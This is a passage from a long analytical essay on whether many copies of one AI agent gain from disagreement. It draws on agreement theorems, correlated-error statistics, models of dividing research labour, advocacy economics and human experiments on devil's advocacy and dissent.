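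Milgrom and Stokey also found that prices could come to reflect everything the traders know even if no one trades. They ask how this could happen if informed traders don't trade, and leave the answer to models of how prices form. The blog post *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that their assumption of rational expectations leaves such models nothing to explain, because every trader can already calculate the equilibrium price. Hayek made a similar complaint about perfect competition. The theorem is good evidence about copies that have finished thinking, but a singleton would want a market because its copies still had thinking to do.

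Less capable copies might still trade. Geanakoplos (1989) studied agents who make mistakes in processing information, such as missing the significance of something that did not happen. He found that ruling out speculation in equilibrium requires stricter conditions than ruling out agreeing to disagree. Some imperfect agents could therefore bet against each other even though they could not have common knowledge that their probabilities differ.

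### How well copies fit the assumptions

The agreement results assume that agents have a common prior, report their probabilities honestly and can carry out any amount of reasoning. In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that, of these assumptions, the common prior fits people worst. He writes that Sunday school lessons partly set five-year-olds' priors, rather than just giving them evidence for updating a shared prior over possible religions. He suggests that different priors are a large part of what makes two people different, rather than "the same person filling two pairs of shoes".

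Copies of one agent come close to being the same person. Aaronson rejects the assumption that people have common priors. Other writers have defended it by tracing a disagreement back to a time before anything had made the two people differ, which may be before their conception. For copies, that time is the moment of copying, so they may well have common priors.

Copies that start with the same prior may not keep it. If a city tells one copy about a levee that failed in a neighbouring town, that copy has gained evidence but its prior is unchanged, so Aumann's agreement theorem still applies. If an engineer alters the copy so that it distrusts levees regardless of the evidence, it has a different prior, and the two copies may never agree. A designer might do this deliberately, since economists have models in which advisers with different priors are useful.

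Shared values matter because copies that both want to keep people from drowning have a reason to tell each other the truth. If the city instead assigns each of them the goal of winning the debate, the reservoir copy may say 2/3 whatever its survey shows, and the levee copy then learns nothing from the announcement. The contest would be a poor way to protect dissent, because it would keep the disagreement going by making the copies less informative.

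### What survives for limited reasoners

Aaronson found that the length of the conversation is not much of an obstacle to agreement, although he had expected agreement to take too long or need too much calculation for real agents. Two agents who want to agree to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, need at most 1/(δε²) messages. They need at most 64 to come within 25 percentage points of each other with a probability of three quarters, and at most 1,000 to come within 10 points with a probability of nine tenths.

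These limits don't depend on how much the agents know. As long as the two agents' estimates are likely to be more than ε apart, each message tends to move an estimate by about ε, in a direction neither agent can predict. An estimate that wanders between 0 and 1 in steps of ε will typically hit one of the ends after about 1/ε² steps. The agents can still reach agreement if they send only "high", "medium" or "low", but the limit then has a larger constant. For bigger groups, the number of messages grows in proportion to the number of agents and to the square of the longest distance a message must travel between any two of them.

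Suppose Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5 per cent, and Alice tells him she puts it at 90. According to Aaronson, a Bayesian Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90 on average, because he will take full account of whatever evidence she must have for her number. A person in her position might hope to move him only to 10 or 15.

Working out what the other agent would have said is hard when there are many possible situations. The levee copy had to do it for only five types of site, but if the copies' knowledge consists of 10,000 yes-or-no facts, there are 2 to the power of 10,000 possible situations. Aaronson uses sampling to avoid considering them all. Each agent draws some situations that it considers possible, then for each of these draws situations that the other agent would consider possible, and so on, with one level for each message to be sent. Both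 agents also add a little random noise to what they announce, which hides the small errors that come from sampling.

With this method the amount of calculation doesn't grow with the number of facts, but it is still enormous. To come within 50 percentage points of each other at least half the time (ε and δ both one half), the agents need more than 2 to the power of 36,864 calls to their basic subroutines, a number with over 11,000 digits. Aaronson says the procedure is not practical, though he expects others to improve on it and thinks real agents could often sample more cleverly than his worst case allows. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) points out that his method also requires agents to compute and sample from correct probabilities given anything that either might observe. The paper proves similar limits on the conversation's length when agents have to agree about several quantities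 at once.

Limited reasoners can manage the number of messages, but nobody has shown that they can do the reasoning between messages. Copies that read each other's estimates and drift towards the middle may agree without having learned what the theorem implies they should. The LessWrong reviewer expects a person imitating the Bayesian procedure to get stuck working out what the other person's estimate of 70 per cent implies, and recommends sharing observations and analysis instead. Copies could do this by exchanging files, at least where the files are small enough for all of them to read.

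Agents that agree may still be wrong. Aaronson considers only whether the agents agree with each other, and he notes that two agents who ignore all their evidence and both answer 1/2 agree without communicating. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists questions that his result leaves open, including when the agreed estimate is approximately right. Aaronson thinks it is difficult to prove anything if the agents' shared prior is wrong, because the truth may be a case that both consider extremely unlikely. Two copies that underestimate the chance of rare floods have this problem, and following the theorem more closely may make them agree more confidently.

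### How many judgements a thousand copies are worth

A second opinion is worth more if it comes from separate evidence. In another example from the review of *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Abigail and Benjamin have a coin that lands on one side 90 per cent of the time, but they don't know which side. Somebody flips it twice and shows each of them one of the flips. Both see heads, so each thinks the coin is 90 per cent likely to favour heads. Their combined evidence makes this 99 per cent likely if they saw different flips, but still 90 per cent if they saw the same one. When they know only each other's probabilities, they settle on about 94 per cent.

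Statisticians have a formula for the value of averaging many copies' opinions. Suppose n copies each estimate how high the next great flood will rise, and the city takes the average. Their errors all have the same variance V, which is the average squared distance of the errors from their mean. Any two copies' errors have a correlation of r, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always rise and fall by the same amount.

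To find the variance of the average, add up the errors, square the sum and divide by n². The square contains n terms that average V, one for each copy, and n(n − 1) terms that average rV, one for each ordered pair of copies. The variance of the average is therefore V(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. An average of m independent judgements would have a variance of V/m, so the n copies are worth

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

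independent judgements.

| Number of copies | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 4.98 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 20 | 5 | 2 |

When r is 0.2, ten copies count as about 3.6 independent judgements and a thousand count as just under 5. Five independent forecasters would do very slightly better than the thousand copies.

Adding copies cannot raise the total above 1/r, because averaging removes only the error that the copies do not share. Suppose each copy is typically wrong by 1 metre, so the variance is 1, and r is 0.2. We can treat 0.2 of this variance as coming from a mistake that all the copies share, and 0.8 as coming from mistakes that each makes separately. With ten copies, the separate part shrinks to 0.08, and the typical error of the average is 0.53 metres. With a thousand copies, or a million, the separate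 part almost vanishes, but the shared part is still 0.2, so the typical error is 0.45 metres.

A singleton with a thousand copies would therefore gain far more from making them less alike than from making more of them. If it halved r from 0.2 to 0.1, the ceiling would rise from 5 to 10. If the copies talk until they all give the same number, their errors become perfectly correlated, and the thousand estimates count as one. That estimate may be excellent if the copies combined their evidence, but if they converged without doing so, the city would have done better to record their estimates before they talked.

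The formula can make copies look more accurate than they are, because variance doesn't include constant bias. If every copy underestimates every flood by half a metre, r could be zero and the average would still be half a metre too low. The formula also applies to averages, whereas a search needs only one success. If a thousand copies with highly correlated errors look for a drug, the one that happens to try the right compound still finds it. But extra copies don't help if their shared way of thinking would keep them all from trying that compound.

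The formula does not include the agents' values. Suppose that half the variance in the copies' errors comes from a faulty river gauge that they all read, a tenth comes from their shared way of thinking, and the rest is independent for each copy. Then r is 0.6, and no number of copies is worth more than 1.7 independent judgements. If the city gives each copy its own gauge, with its own faults, r falls to 0.1 and the ceiling rises to 10, although the copies' values haven't changed. Two rival insurance companies with no shared goals will also make correlated errors if they both rely on the faulty gauge. Researchers have to measure the correlation, as they have begun to do for AI models, because they can't infer it from what the agents want.

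Shared values could still raise r indirectly. If all the copies want to prevent drowning and think the rainfall records are the most useful thing to read, each may decide to read them. The copies would then share the errors in those records, and none would have looked at the levees.

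## Formal models of dividing research and advocacy among agents with one goal

Copies that all read the rainfall records may each have chosen sensibly and still have divided their work badly. Philip Kitcher studied this problem among scientists in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). He imagines a day in 1787 when the evidence gives 51 per cent support to the old theory of burning, which relied on a substance called phlogiston, and 49 per cent to Lavoisier's new chemistry. At noon, an experiment by Lavoisier reverses the percentages. If every chemist follows the evidence, they all work on phlogiston that morning and all drop it when they hear the result. Nobody has made a mistake, but a ruler directing the chemists would have kept some of them on each theory throughout.

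According to Kitcher, wanting to reach the truth personally is a reason to work on the likelier theory, while wanting the community to reach it can be a reason to work on a theory one thinks is probably false. He calls scientists who would do the latter altruistically rational, and describes real people as imperfectly altruistic. Copies that shared a final goal might come closer to his ideal.

### Ten copies and a cure

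Suppose ten copies are looking for a cure for a disease, and only one method can produce it. They give method A a 0.6 chance of being the right one and method B a 0.3 chance, and leave 0.1 for some method that none of them has thought of. If n copies work on the right method, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5ⁿ, as if each independently had an even chance. As in Kitcher's model, anyone can tell a real cure from a false one.

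If all ten copies work on A, their probability of finding the cure is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰), or 0.599. If five work on each method, the probability is 0.9 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or 0.872. The tenth copy on A adds only about 0.0006, because the other nine would almost certainly succeed if A were right, whereas the first copy on B adds 0.15.

Kitcher gives a general formula for cases like this. If n workers on a method succeed with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), and there are N workers in all, the best number to put on the more promising method is

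n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k.

Here k is ln 2, or about 0.69, and n comes to 5.5, so five and six are equally good.

The copies can divide like this without rivalry. Each wants somebody to find the cure, and the later ones can see that they would do more good working on B. A copy that goes to B still believes that A is more likely to succeed. That would be a drawback in a debate, where Mill wanted opponents who believe what they say, but it matters less in a laboratory, because whether a drug works doesn't depend on what the person testing it believes.

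The exact wording of the goal matters, though. Suppose the original model wanted to be on the team that finds the cure, and every copy inherits this wish word for word. The first copy chooses A, where its chance is 0.3 instead of 0.15. Any copy that joins it has at least a 0.45 chance, while a team on B can never have more than a 0.3 chance. All ten therefore end up on A, and the probability of a cure falls to 0.599. The copies have the same goal in one sense, but "the team I am on" can refer to a different team for each copy.

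Copies that think alike may also have trouble splitting up if they can't talk. Each works out that five of them should choose B, but it doesn't know whether it is one of the five. The designer could solve this by numbering the copies. If each copy instead tosses a coin to choose its method, the group does nearly as well, finding the cure with a probability of about 0.849.

The formula assumes that copies working on the same method succeed or fail independently. If they all make the same mistakes, ten copies on A are no more likely to find the cure than one, and their chance is 0.3. Any division that puts at least one copy on each method raises it to 0.45. Correlated error lowers the chance of success but increases the benefit of dividing the work.

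### The method nobody has listed

Dividing the copies between A and B can't raise the chance of success above 0.9, however many copies there are, because there is a 0.1 chance that neither method is right. If the copies knew what the third method was and still gave it a 0.1 chance of being right, they could assign four copies to A, four to B and two to the third, and would succeed with a probability of 0.919. They don't try the third method because none of them has thought of it. Offering them a prize would not reveal it, but a laboratory with different training might have thought of it.

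If the copies think A and B might both be wrong, they can assign a copy to look for other methods. Here they give that possibility a probability of 0.1. Taking one copy off A or B lowers the probability of success by about 0.009, so the group gains by reassigning it if it has at least a one in ten chance of finding a cure when A and B are both wrong. But if the original model was certain that either A or B must be right, every copy will share its certainty and none will look for other methods.

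### Prizes and credit

Kitcher also imagines a community of ruthless egoists who care only about winning a prize. If a method works, everyone who used it has an equal chance of getting the prize. Among ten such egoists looking for the same cure, seven settle on method A and three on method B. Someone on A has an 8.5 per cent chance of the prize and would have 7 per cent after moving to B. Someone on B has nearly 9 per cent and would have 7.5 per cent after moving to A. So nobody moves, and the probability of a cure is 0.858. The egoists are far more likely to find a cure than people who each want to be on the successful team, and slightly less likely than copies that only want the cure found.

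Personal ambition can also fail to divide researchers among methods when a common goal would succeed. Some methods yield little until a critical mass of people work on them. If everyone is working on method A, a prize-seeker who switched to such a method alone would achieve almost nothing, so nobody switches. Kitcher's remedy is laboratories whose directors can take their whole staff with them. Copies with a common goal could agree to switch together.

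Spreading out is not always right. When Kitcher turns from methods to theories, he compares putting everyone on the likelier theory with giving both a proper trial. The first choice gains u₁ if that theory is true and loses u₁ if it is false. The second gains a smaller amount, u₂, if the true theory overcomes its difficulties, which happens with probability p. If the theories have probabilities q₁ and q₂, it is better to try both when

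pu₂ > (q₁ − q₂)u₁.

Suppose u₂ is half of u₁ and p is one half. The left side is then a quarter of u₁, so the community should try both theories when the odds are 51 to 49, but put everyone on the likelier one when they are 90 to 10. This result relies on the assumption, which Kitcher calls very optimistic, that a theory which overcomes all its difficulties is true.

Scientists give most of the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), explains this custom as a way of spreading resources among research programmes to society's benefit. Romero, in *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017), objects that the custom discourages scientists from repeating each other's work, and that the case for it rests on strong assumptions about how well findings would hold up. Copies that wanted no credit would lack this reason to avoid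 repeating an experiment, though they might still repeat its mistakes.

### Keeping a search open

The ten copies know the odds from the start, but more often people learn how good a method is only by using it, and early luck can mislead them. Kevin Zollman uses stomach ulcers as an example in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2009). In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer reported that he had found no bacteria living in stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients, but he had used a stain that does not show the relevant species well. On Zollman's account, most researchers then gave up the largely correct idea that bacteria cause ulcers, and the field lost about 30 years.

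Zollman simulated agents choosing between two methods, one that works 50 per cent of the time and one that works 49.9 per cent. In each round, every agent makes 1,000 attempts with the method it currently thinks is better, sees its neighbours' results, and revises its estimates. The better method gives only one extra success per thousand attempts on average, while chance typically moves the count by about 16. A lucky run with the worse method can therefore persuade every agent that sees it to use that method, and if the whole group does so, nobody keeps testing the better one. Groups in which each agent had only two neighbours found the better method more often than groups in which every agent saw everyone's results.

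Stubbornness had a similar effect. The agents begin as if they had already seen some trials. An agent that begins with the equivalent of 2 successes in 4 trials and then sees 480 in 1,000 lowers its estimate from 50 per cent to 48, while one that begins with 3,500 in 7,000 lowers it only to 49.75. When Zollman made the agents very stubborn, the groups that shared everything did best. But when stubborn agents also saw little of each other's work, they often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds. A singleton might keep its copies diverse by limiting what they hear or by making them slow to change their minds, but these failures to agree are a reason not to do both.

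The case for limiting what agents hear from one another is fragile. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* repeats Zollman's simulations with other success rates and group sizes, and his original results do not hold there. Zollman also assumes that agents never use a method they think is worse, partly because each may prefer to leave the exploring to others. Copies with a common goal lack that motive, so a few could keep testing the unpopular method while all of them read every result.

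The agents could also be less eager to copy the leader, since copying was the worry about the thousand searchers in the 2008 thread. In the simulations in *Better than Best*, agents who switch to a randomly chosen better solution can outperform agents who always switch to the best one they know. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many ways of improving group decisions, including inertia and noisy messages, work by preserving a variety of solutions while the group decides. None of these methods requires the agents to have different goals.

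### Two advocates or one investigator

*Advocates* (1999), by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, explains why an organisation might hire two people to argue opposite sides of a question instead of one person to study both. In the paper's basic model, looking for evidence takes effort that the employer can't see, and the employer can only make pay depend on its final decision.

Suppose a city can raise the level of its reservoir, which helps in a drought, lower it, which makes room for floodwater, or leave it alone. Someone who looks for evidence for raising the level finds it with probability 0.4, and the same goes for evidence for lowering it. Each search takes £100 worth of the searcher's effort. The city changes the level if the evidence points only one way. If the evidence points both ways, or there is none, the city leaves the level alone.

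The city offers a lone investigator a prize for a change in the level, because a prize for leaving it alone would also go to someone who had done nothing. One search leads to a change 40 per cent of the time. Searching both sides raises this only to 48 per cent, because the second search often turns up evidence that cancels out the first. To make the second search worth £100 to the investigator, the city has to offer a prize of £1,250, so it expects to pay £600 for £200 worth of work. If each search had an even chance of finding something, the second would not make a change more likely, and no prize would be large enough to motivate it.

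Now suppose the city hires two advocates, and pays one if the city raises the level and the other if the city lowers it. Each wins by finding evidence when the opponent finds none, which happens with probability 0.24. A prize of about £417 covers the effort, and the city expects to pay £200 in total. The evidence an advocate finds can undermine the opponent's case but never the advocate's own. Using advocates also protects the city against concealment. An investigator who found evidence on both sides could hide the evidence for one side and collect the prize, whereas each advocate has a reason to produce what the other would hide.

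Copies that only want the reservoir at the right level would search for evidence on both sides without a prize, if the searches were worth doing. Like the city, they value evidence that cancels out what the first search found, because it stops the city from making a mistake. They also have no reason to hide what they find. This argument for advocates is therefore much weaker for agents that need no pay. *Partisan Advocates* extends the model and finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones, but this saving doesn't apply to copies that work without pay.

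There may be other reasons to use advocates. For example, a single investigator might stop looking after finding a good case for one side, but that depends on how its mind works and needs to be tested with experiments. Copies may also have other work they would rather do. *Motivating Agents to Acquire Information* (2017) studies two advisers who care about a decision but whom the decision maker can't pay. The best rule takes advantage of their desire to influence the decision by making it extremely sensitive to the evidence they jointly provide.

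### An adviser with a different prior

In *Opinions as Incentives* (2009), Yeon-Koo Che and Navin Kartik study an adviser who wants exactly what the decision maker wants but starts with a different prior. Both know that their priors differ. The adviser must spend its own effort to look for evidence, and can withhold what it finds but not forge it.

Suppose the city is building levees for the next great flood, and being wrong by d metres gives both the city and the adviser a loss of d². The city's best guess is 4 metres and the adviser's is 5, each with a variance of 1. A study would give a measurement whose error variance is also 1, so each would move halfway from their own guess to the measurement.

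Suppose first that everyone will see the study's result. Without a study, the city builds for 4 metres, which the adviser thinks is a metre too low. The adviser expects the study to show about 5 metres, which would lead the city to build for 4.5 and reduce the loss due to their disagreement from 1 to 0.25. Knowing more about the flood is worth another 0.5, so the adviser expects to gain 1.25 in total. An adviser who agreed with the city would gain only the 0.5, and would put less effort into getting the study done. The city expects the study to show about 4 metres and persuade the adviser.

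The adviser will sometimes hide a result that only it has seen. Suppose the study shows 3 metres, and the city will build for 4 if it hears nothing. After seeing the study, the adviser thinks 4 is right, but the city would lower its plan to 3.5 if it saw the result, so the adviser says nothing. The adviser would report a result below 2 metres, because then even it would think 4 was much too high. A city that understands this will be suspicious of an adviser that claims to have found nothing, and will build for somewhat less than 4. This gives the adviser a further reason to look for evidence it can show.

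An adviser whose opinion differs from the decision maker's puts in more effort but shares less of what it finds. Che and Kartik prove that some difference of opinion is still better for the decision maker than none, because if the difference is small enough, the adviser hides hardly anything and the extra effort outweighs the lost information.

A difference in values works less well. Suppose the adviser expects a 4-metre flood, as the city does, but wants the levees a metre higher than the flood, whatever its height. It expects the levees to be a metre lower than it wants, with or without the study. If everybody sees the result, the adviser gains 0.5 from the study, the same as an adviser who agrees with the city about everything. If the result is private, the adviser works harder to avoid suspicion, but it also hides evidence, and in Che and Kartik's model a small difference in values need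 not help the decision maker at all. Disagreement about facts is therefore more useful, and copies with the same final goal can have it.

However, the adviser must not make the final decision. If it did, it would have nobody to persuade, and without a study it would build for 5 metres, so its gain from the study would drop to 0.5. Che and Kartik conclude that the decision maker should keep its authority. This kind of disagreement can therefore benefit a singleton without making it easier to replace.

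Che and Kartik's argument also depends on research being a burden to the adviser that the decision maker doesn't count. They show that if the chance of finding evidence were fixed, an adviser who agreed with the decision maker would be best, because it would hide nothing. A copy that treated the city's costs and benefits as its own would do as much research as the city wanted. A copy with a different prior might do more research than the city thought worthwhile and then hide some of the results.

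A copy that shares a decision-maker's goals can still be a poor adviser if it makes the same errors. Park and Squintani (2024) study a leader who can consult either a closely aligned adviser, whose information may be correlated with the leader's own, or a more biased one with independent information. They find a trade-off between alignment and independence. A singleton that consults its own copy is close to the extreme case of the first option.

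### Making copies disagree

A city that wanted a dissenting copy could assign one the goal of winning the argument for 5 metres. The copy would still expect a 4-metre flood. In Che and Kartik's terms, it would have a different preference but the same opinion, so it would not expect a study to help its case. It might still make its opponents work harder, which Che and Kartik suggest a devil's advocate can do as long as nobody knows the advocate's real view. But copies of one agent can often guess each other's real views by consulting their own.

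The city could instead alter a copy so that it really expected 5 metres. The copy would not be pretending in the ordinary sense, because it would bet on 5 metres, plan for 5 when nobody was watching, and lower its estimate if a study came out low. It doesn't matter much that somebody else caused the belief, since teachers cause many beliefs that their pupils sincerely hold.

The difficulty comes when the copy finds out why it has the belief. Suppose the city tossed a coin to decide which copy would expect the higher flood. A coin toss is not evidence about floods, so a copy that reasons well should apparently return to the guess it shared with the others. To prevent this, the city would have to hide what it had done or make the copy unable to draw that conclusion. The dissent would then be sincere, but it would depend on deception or a deliberate flaw in the copy's reasoning.

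Giving the copies different evidence avoids this difficulty. The copy that read the rainfall records can learn that the city assigned them by lot and still have good reason to believe them. But its disagreement with the levee copy may end once they exchange files, so the city would have to decide how long to delay the exchange. Waiting too long could lead to the same problem as with Zollman's stubborn agents.

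The city could also give the copies different ways of thinking, for example by training them on different material. Researchers have tried giving AI agents different roles and starting points. A copy that could defend its method on the merits would not have to abandon it just because it learned that the city had chosen it. But the city can choose only among methods it has thought of, so it could make a copy that prefers B to A but couldn't deliberately make one that prefers the unlisted method. Random changes might produce such a copy, but the city would then have to let it work for a while on something that every other copy considered a mistake.

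## Experiments with people: sincere dissent, assigned dissent and independent teams

Companies and committees often assign a devil's advocate to argue against the plan everyone prefers, much as the city assigned a copy to argue for the reservoir. Psychologists have tested whether a devil's advocate helps a group as much as a member who really disagrees.

### The same arguments from a believer and an advocate

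The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues published two experiments on dissent in 2001, and she recounts them in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed by computer how much an injured person should receive for pain and suffering. They chose from eight ranges, the lowest $1 to $75,000 and the highest over $525,000. The researchers had picked a case in which people tend to favour a low sum, and every participant chose less than $150,000.

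Participants thought they were reading each other's messages, but the researchers had written them beforehand. Each participant learned from the first ballot that two of the others agreed with them. In some groups the remaining person, B, agreed too. In others B argued for a high sum, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were the same in both cases, and participants did not know the advocate's own view.

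Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter listed the most thoughts that were their own rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and they considered both sides fairly evenly. Those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts in favour of the position they already held. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) describes this as bolstering the initial view.

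Nemeth's explanation is that people know an advocate is acting, and that nobody can persuade an actor to change position. Someone answering an advocate may therefore treat the objections as an exercise and feel more certain after replying to each one. The experiment found that people bolstered their own views more with an advocate than with a sincere dissenter, but it doesn't show that an advocate is worse than no dissenter at all.

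The second experiment tested whether knowing what the advocate believed would help. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and one member was an accomplice who typed the same prepared comments in every group. Some participants met a sincere dissenter. Others met an advocate whose real view they didn't know, one they knew disagreed with the assigned position, or one they knew believed it. Participants then proposed as many solutions as they could.

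People who had met the sincere dissenter came up with more solutions, and more creative ones, than people who had met any of the advocates. The three kinds of advocate did not differ on any measure. An advocate who everyone knew believed the assigned position had no more effect than one known to disagree with it.

Mill preferred sincere opponents because he expected them to make a stronger case. In these experiments the believer and the advocate made the same case, so the difference must come from how people listened. In the last comparison, both speakers also held the same belief, but one had chosen to speak up and the other had been asked to. Nemeth thinks people respond to the courage it takes to speak up unasked, and someone who does so against a majority may hold their view more firmly.

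This effect probably would not carry over to copies. A copy that judged an argument only by its content would respond the same way whether another copy had volunteered it or been assigned it. The city could also remove the label and pass on only the argument. But people wrote most of the text that AI models learn from, and a model may have picked up their habit of discounting an advocate. Researchers would have to test for this in the models themselves.

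Neither experiment measured whether people reached the right answer. Someone who considers both sides of an injury claim may still award the wrong sum, and a long list of creative solutions may not contain a good one.

### Looking for evidence on one side

Groups that agree also tend to look for information that supports what they already favour. A council that prefers levees, for example, might order three reports on the advantages of levees and none on their failures. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied this bias in 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations, divided into groups of three.

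In some three-person groups, all the members had chosen the same alternative before they met, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to prevent one-sided searches for information. Confidence seems to have been an important part of the reason. People who discover that a colleague disagrees presumably become less sure of themselves and more willing to read the case against their choice.

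This result is more likely to apply to copies, because it doesn't depend only on human psychology. A sincere opponent's belief is itself some evidence, like the hydrologist's belief in the reservoir, so a copy that faces such an opponent has a good reason to be less confident and look further.

### Groups in which nobody has the right answer

A dissenter might help a group simply by being right. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) tested whether disagreement also helps when everyone is wrong. Students had to choose a pilot for an airline. Candidate C had seven good points and three bad ones, while candidates A, B and D each had four good and six bad.

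Each student saw all four good points of A, B and D but only two of their six bad ones, along with three good and three bad points of C. Their lists differed, so a group of three had the full list between them. In a pretest, 87 per cent of people given the full list chose C, compared with 11 per cent of those given a partial list.

The experimenters asked the students which candidate they preferred, and then put together groups whose members agreed or disagreed. They told every group that its members had different information and that one candidate was clearly the best. The students had to reach a unanimous decision, and if it was correct, all of them entered a raffle for music vouchers. The results for 135 groups were:

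| Information and opinions before the discussion | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|
| Everyone had the full list | 19 of 19 (100%) |
| Partial lists, everyone preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Partial lists, members disagreed but nobody preferred C | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Partial lists, members disagreed and one preferred C | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Disagreement therefore helped even when nobody began with the right answer, though it helped much more when somebody did. It made no difference whether the group was split two to one or all three members preferred different candidates.

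The groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71 per cent of the information, compared with about 15 minutes and 54 per cent for the groups that agreed. In one group that agreed, the members found that they all preferred the same candidate and chose him without mentioning a single fact. Statistical analysis suggested that disagreement helped by making groups discuss candidate C more. This fits Nemeth's view, quoted in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that a majority gets its power from being unanimous and that even a mistaken challenger frees people from that power.

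The evidence for the benefit of mistaken dissent is not strong. If such dissent made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 7 and 26 per cent would still arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time. In the 1985 experiment that started this line of research, 12 per cent of the groups meant to disagree found the right answer, compared with 24 per cent of those meant to agree. But Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that the 1985 experiment tried to produce disagreement by giving people different information, which only partly worked. Their own experiment grouped people by what they really thought.

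The airline experiment is close to the case of copies that share a goal. All the students in a group wanted to find the best pilot, and they would enter the raffle together or not at all. They still disagreed because they had read different information, and this disagreement did not require different values to be real or useful.

But copies may need this kind of help less than people do. The experimenters took away the information sheets before the discussion, so the students had to work from memory. Copies with short enough files could exchange them and would then have full information, like the 19 groups that were given it and all chose C.

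### When assigned opposition works

Business researchers have often compared a devil's advocate with no opposition, rather than with a sincere opponent, and found that the advocate helps. In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan reported that groups with assigned opposition made better decisions than groups that simply sought consensus. They tested both devil's advocacy, in which the opponent criticises the favoured plan, and dialectical inquiry, in which the opponent must also present a rival plan.

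Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, found that groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry produced significantly better recommendations, and identified better assumptions, than their average member did alone. Consensus groups did not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that earlier research found both techniques better than relying on an expert without any conflict.

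Researchers disagree about whether dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy works better. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) describes two experiments in which business students and experienced managers ran companies in a simulation. Dialectical inquiry left their companies in a better long-term position than devil's advocacy or consensus did. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, 1994) studied 25 groups working on a complicated planning task. Groups using devil's advocacy identified better assumptions than those using dialectical inquiry, but took longer to make a plan. Devil's advocacy groups whose members thought about problems in less complex ways made worse recommendations than all the other groups.

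These results are compatible with Nemeth's, because an assigned opponent can be better than none and still do less than a sincere one. Nemeth also gave her advocates a script, so her experiments could not measure how much a group gains when someone spends an hour looking for flaws in its plan. An advocate in an ordinary meeting has to find the objections, and can find good ones without being convinced by them.

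The benefit might come from the procedure rather than the dissent. Both techniques make a group discuss its assumptions and answer criticism, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggest that this structure could explain the better decisions. If so, a singleton could benefit too, because copies can follow a procedure whatever they believe. But if the advocate must find the objections, copies may all overlook the same ones.

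### Teams that argue more

Most of these groups met for a single task, and people who work together for years have more time to become annoyed with each other. *The paradox of team conflict revisited* (Yuan, Yin and Sun, 2025) combined the results of 251 articles on conflict and performance, which covered 268 separate samples of teams. Teams that reported more conflict tended to perform worse, whether the conflict was about the content of the work, how to carry it out, personal matters or status.

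Researchers had hoped that task conflict, or disagreement about the work itself, would be an exception. A 2003 meta-analysis found a weak negative correlation of −0.23 between task conflict and performance across 25 samples. In 2012 another team found a correlation of only −0.01 across 95 samples. Across 211 samples, Yuan and colleagues again found a negative relationship, but its strength varied a lot between settings.

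This is good evidence that teams don't generally do better by arguing more, but weaker evidence that arguments make teams perform badly. The studies relied on team members' own reports of how much conflict they had, and a team may also argue because its project is failing. A single survey score doesn't show whether one engineer found a serious flaw or two engineers repeated the same dispute at every meeting.

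Some of the harm probably depends on human feelings. Yuan and colleagues explain that people who are already on bad terms may take criticism of their work as a personal attack, and that struggles over status can stop people from sharing information. Copies that only wanted the city to be safe would have no reason to care which of them ranked highest, so they might be able to disagree about levees without these problems. Rewarding the copies for winning could bring some of them back.

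### Separate authors with the same mistakes

In the experiments described so far, people talk to each other. Engineers have also tried to get the benefit of several opinions by keeping people apart. In N-version programming, several programmers separately write a program for the same task, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If each of three programs fails on one input in a thousand, and they fail independently, at least two will fail on the same input about three times in a million.

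*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same written requirements and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million simulated cases.

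The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 17 others gave the right answer more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as expected if they had failed independently, and in two of those cases eight programs failed at once.

Some programs' failures overlapped heavily. In the million cases, one program from Virginia failed 323 times and one from California failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same case. But the Californian program failed in all 323 cases where the Virginian program did.

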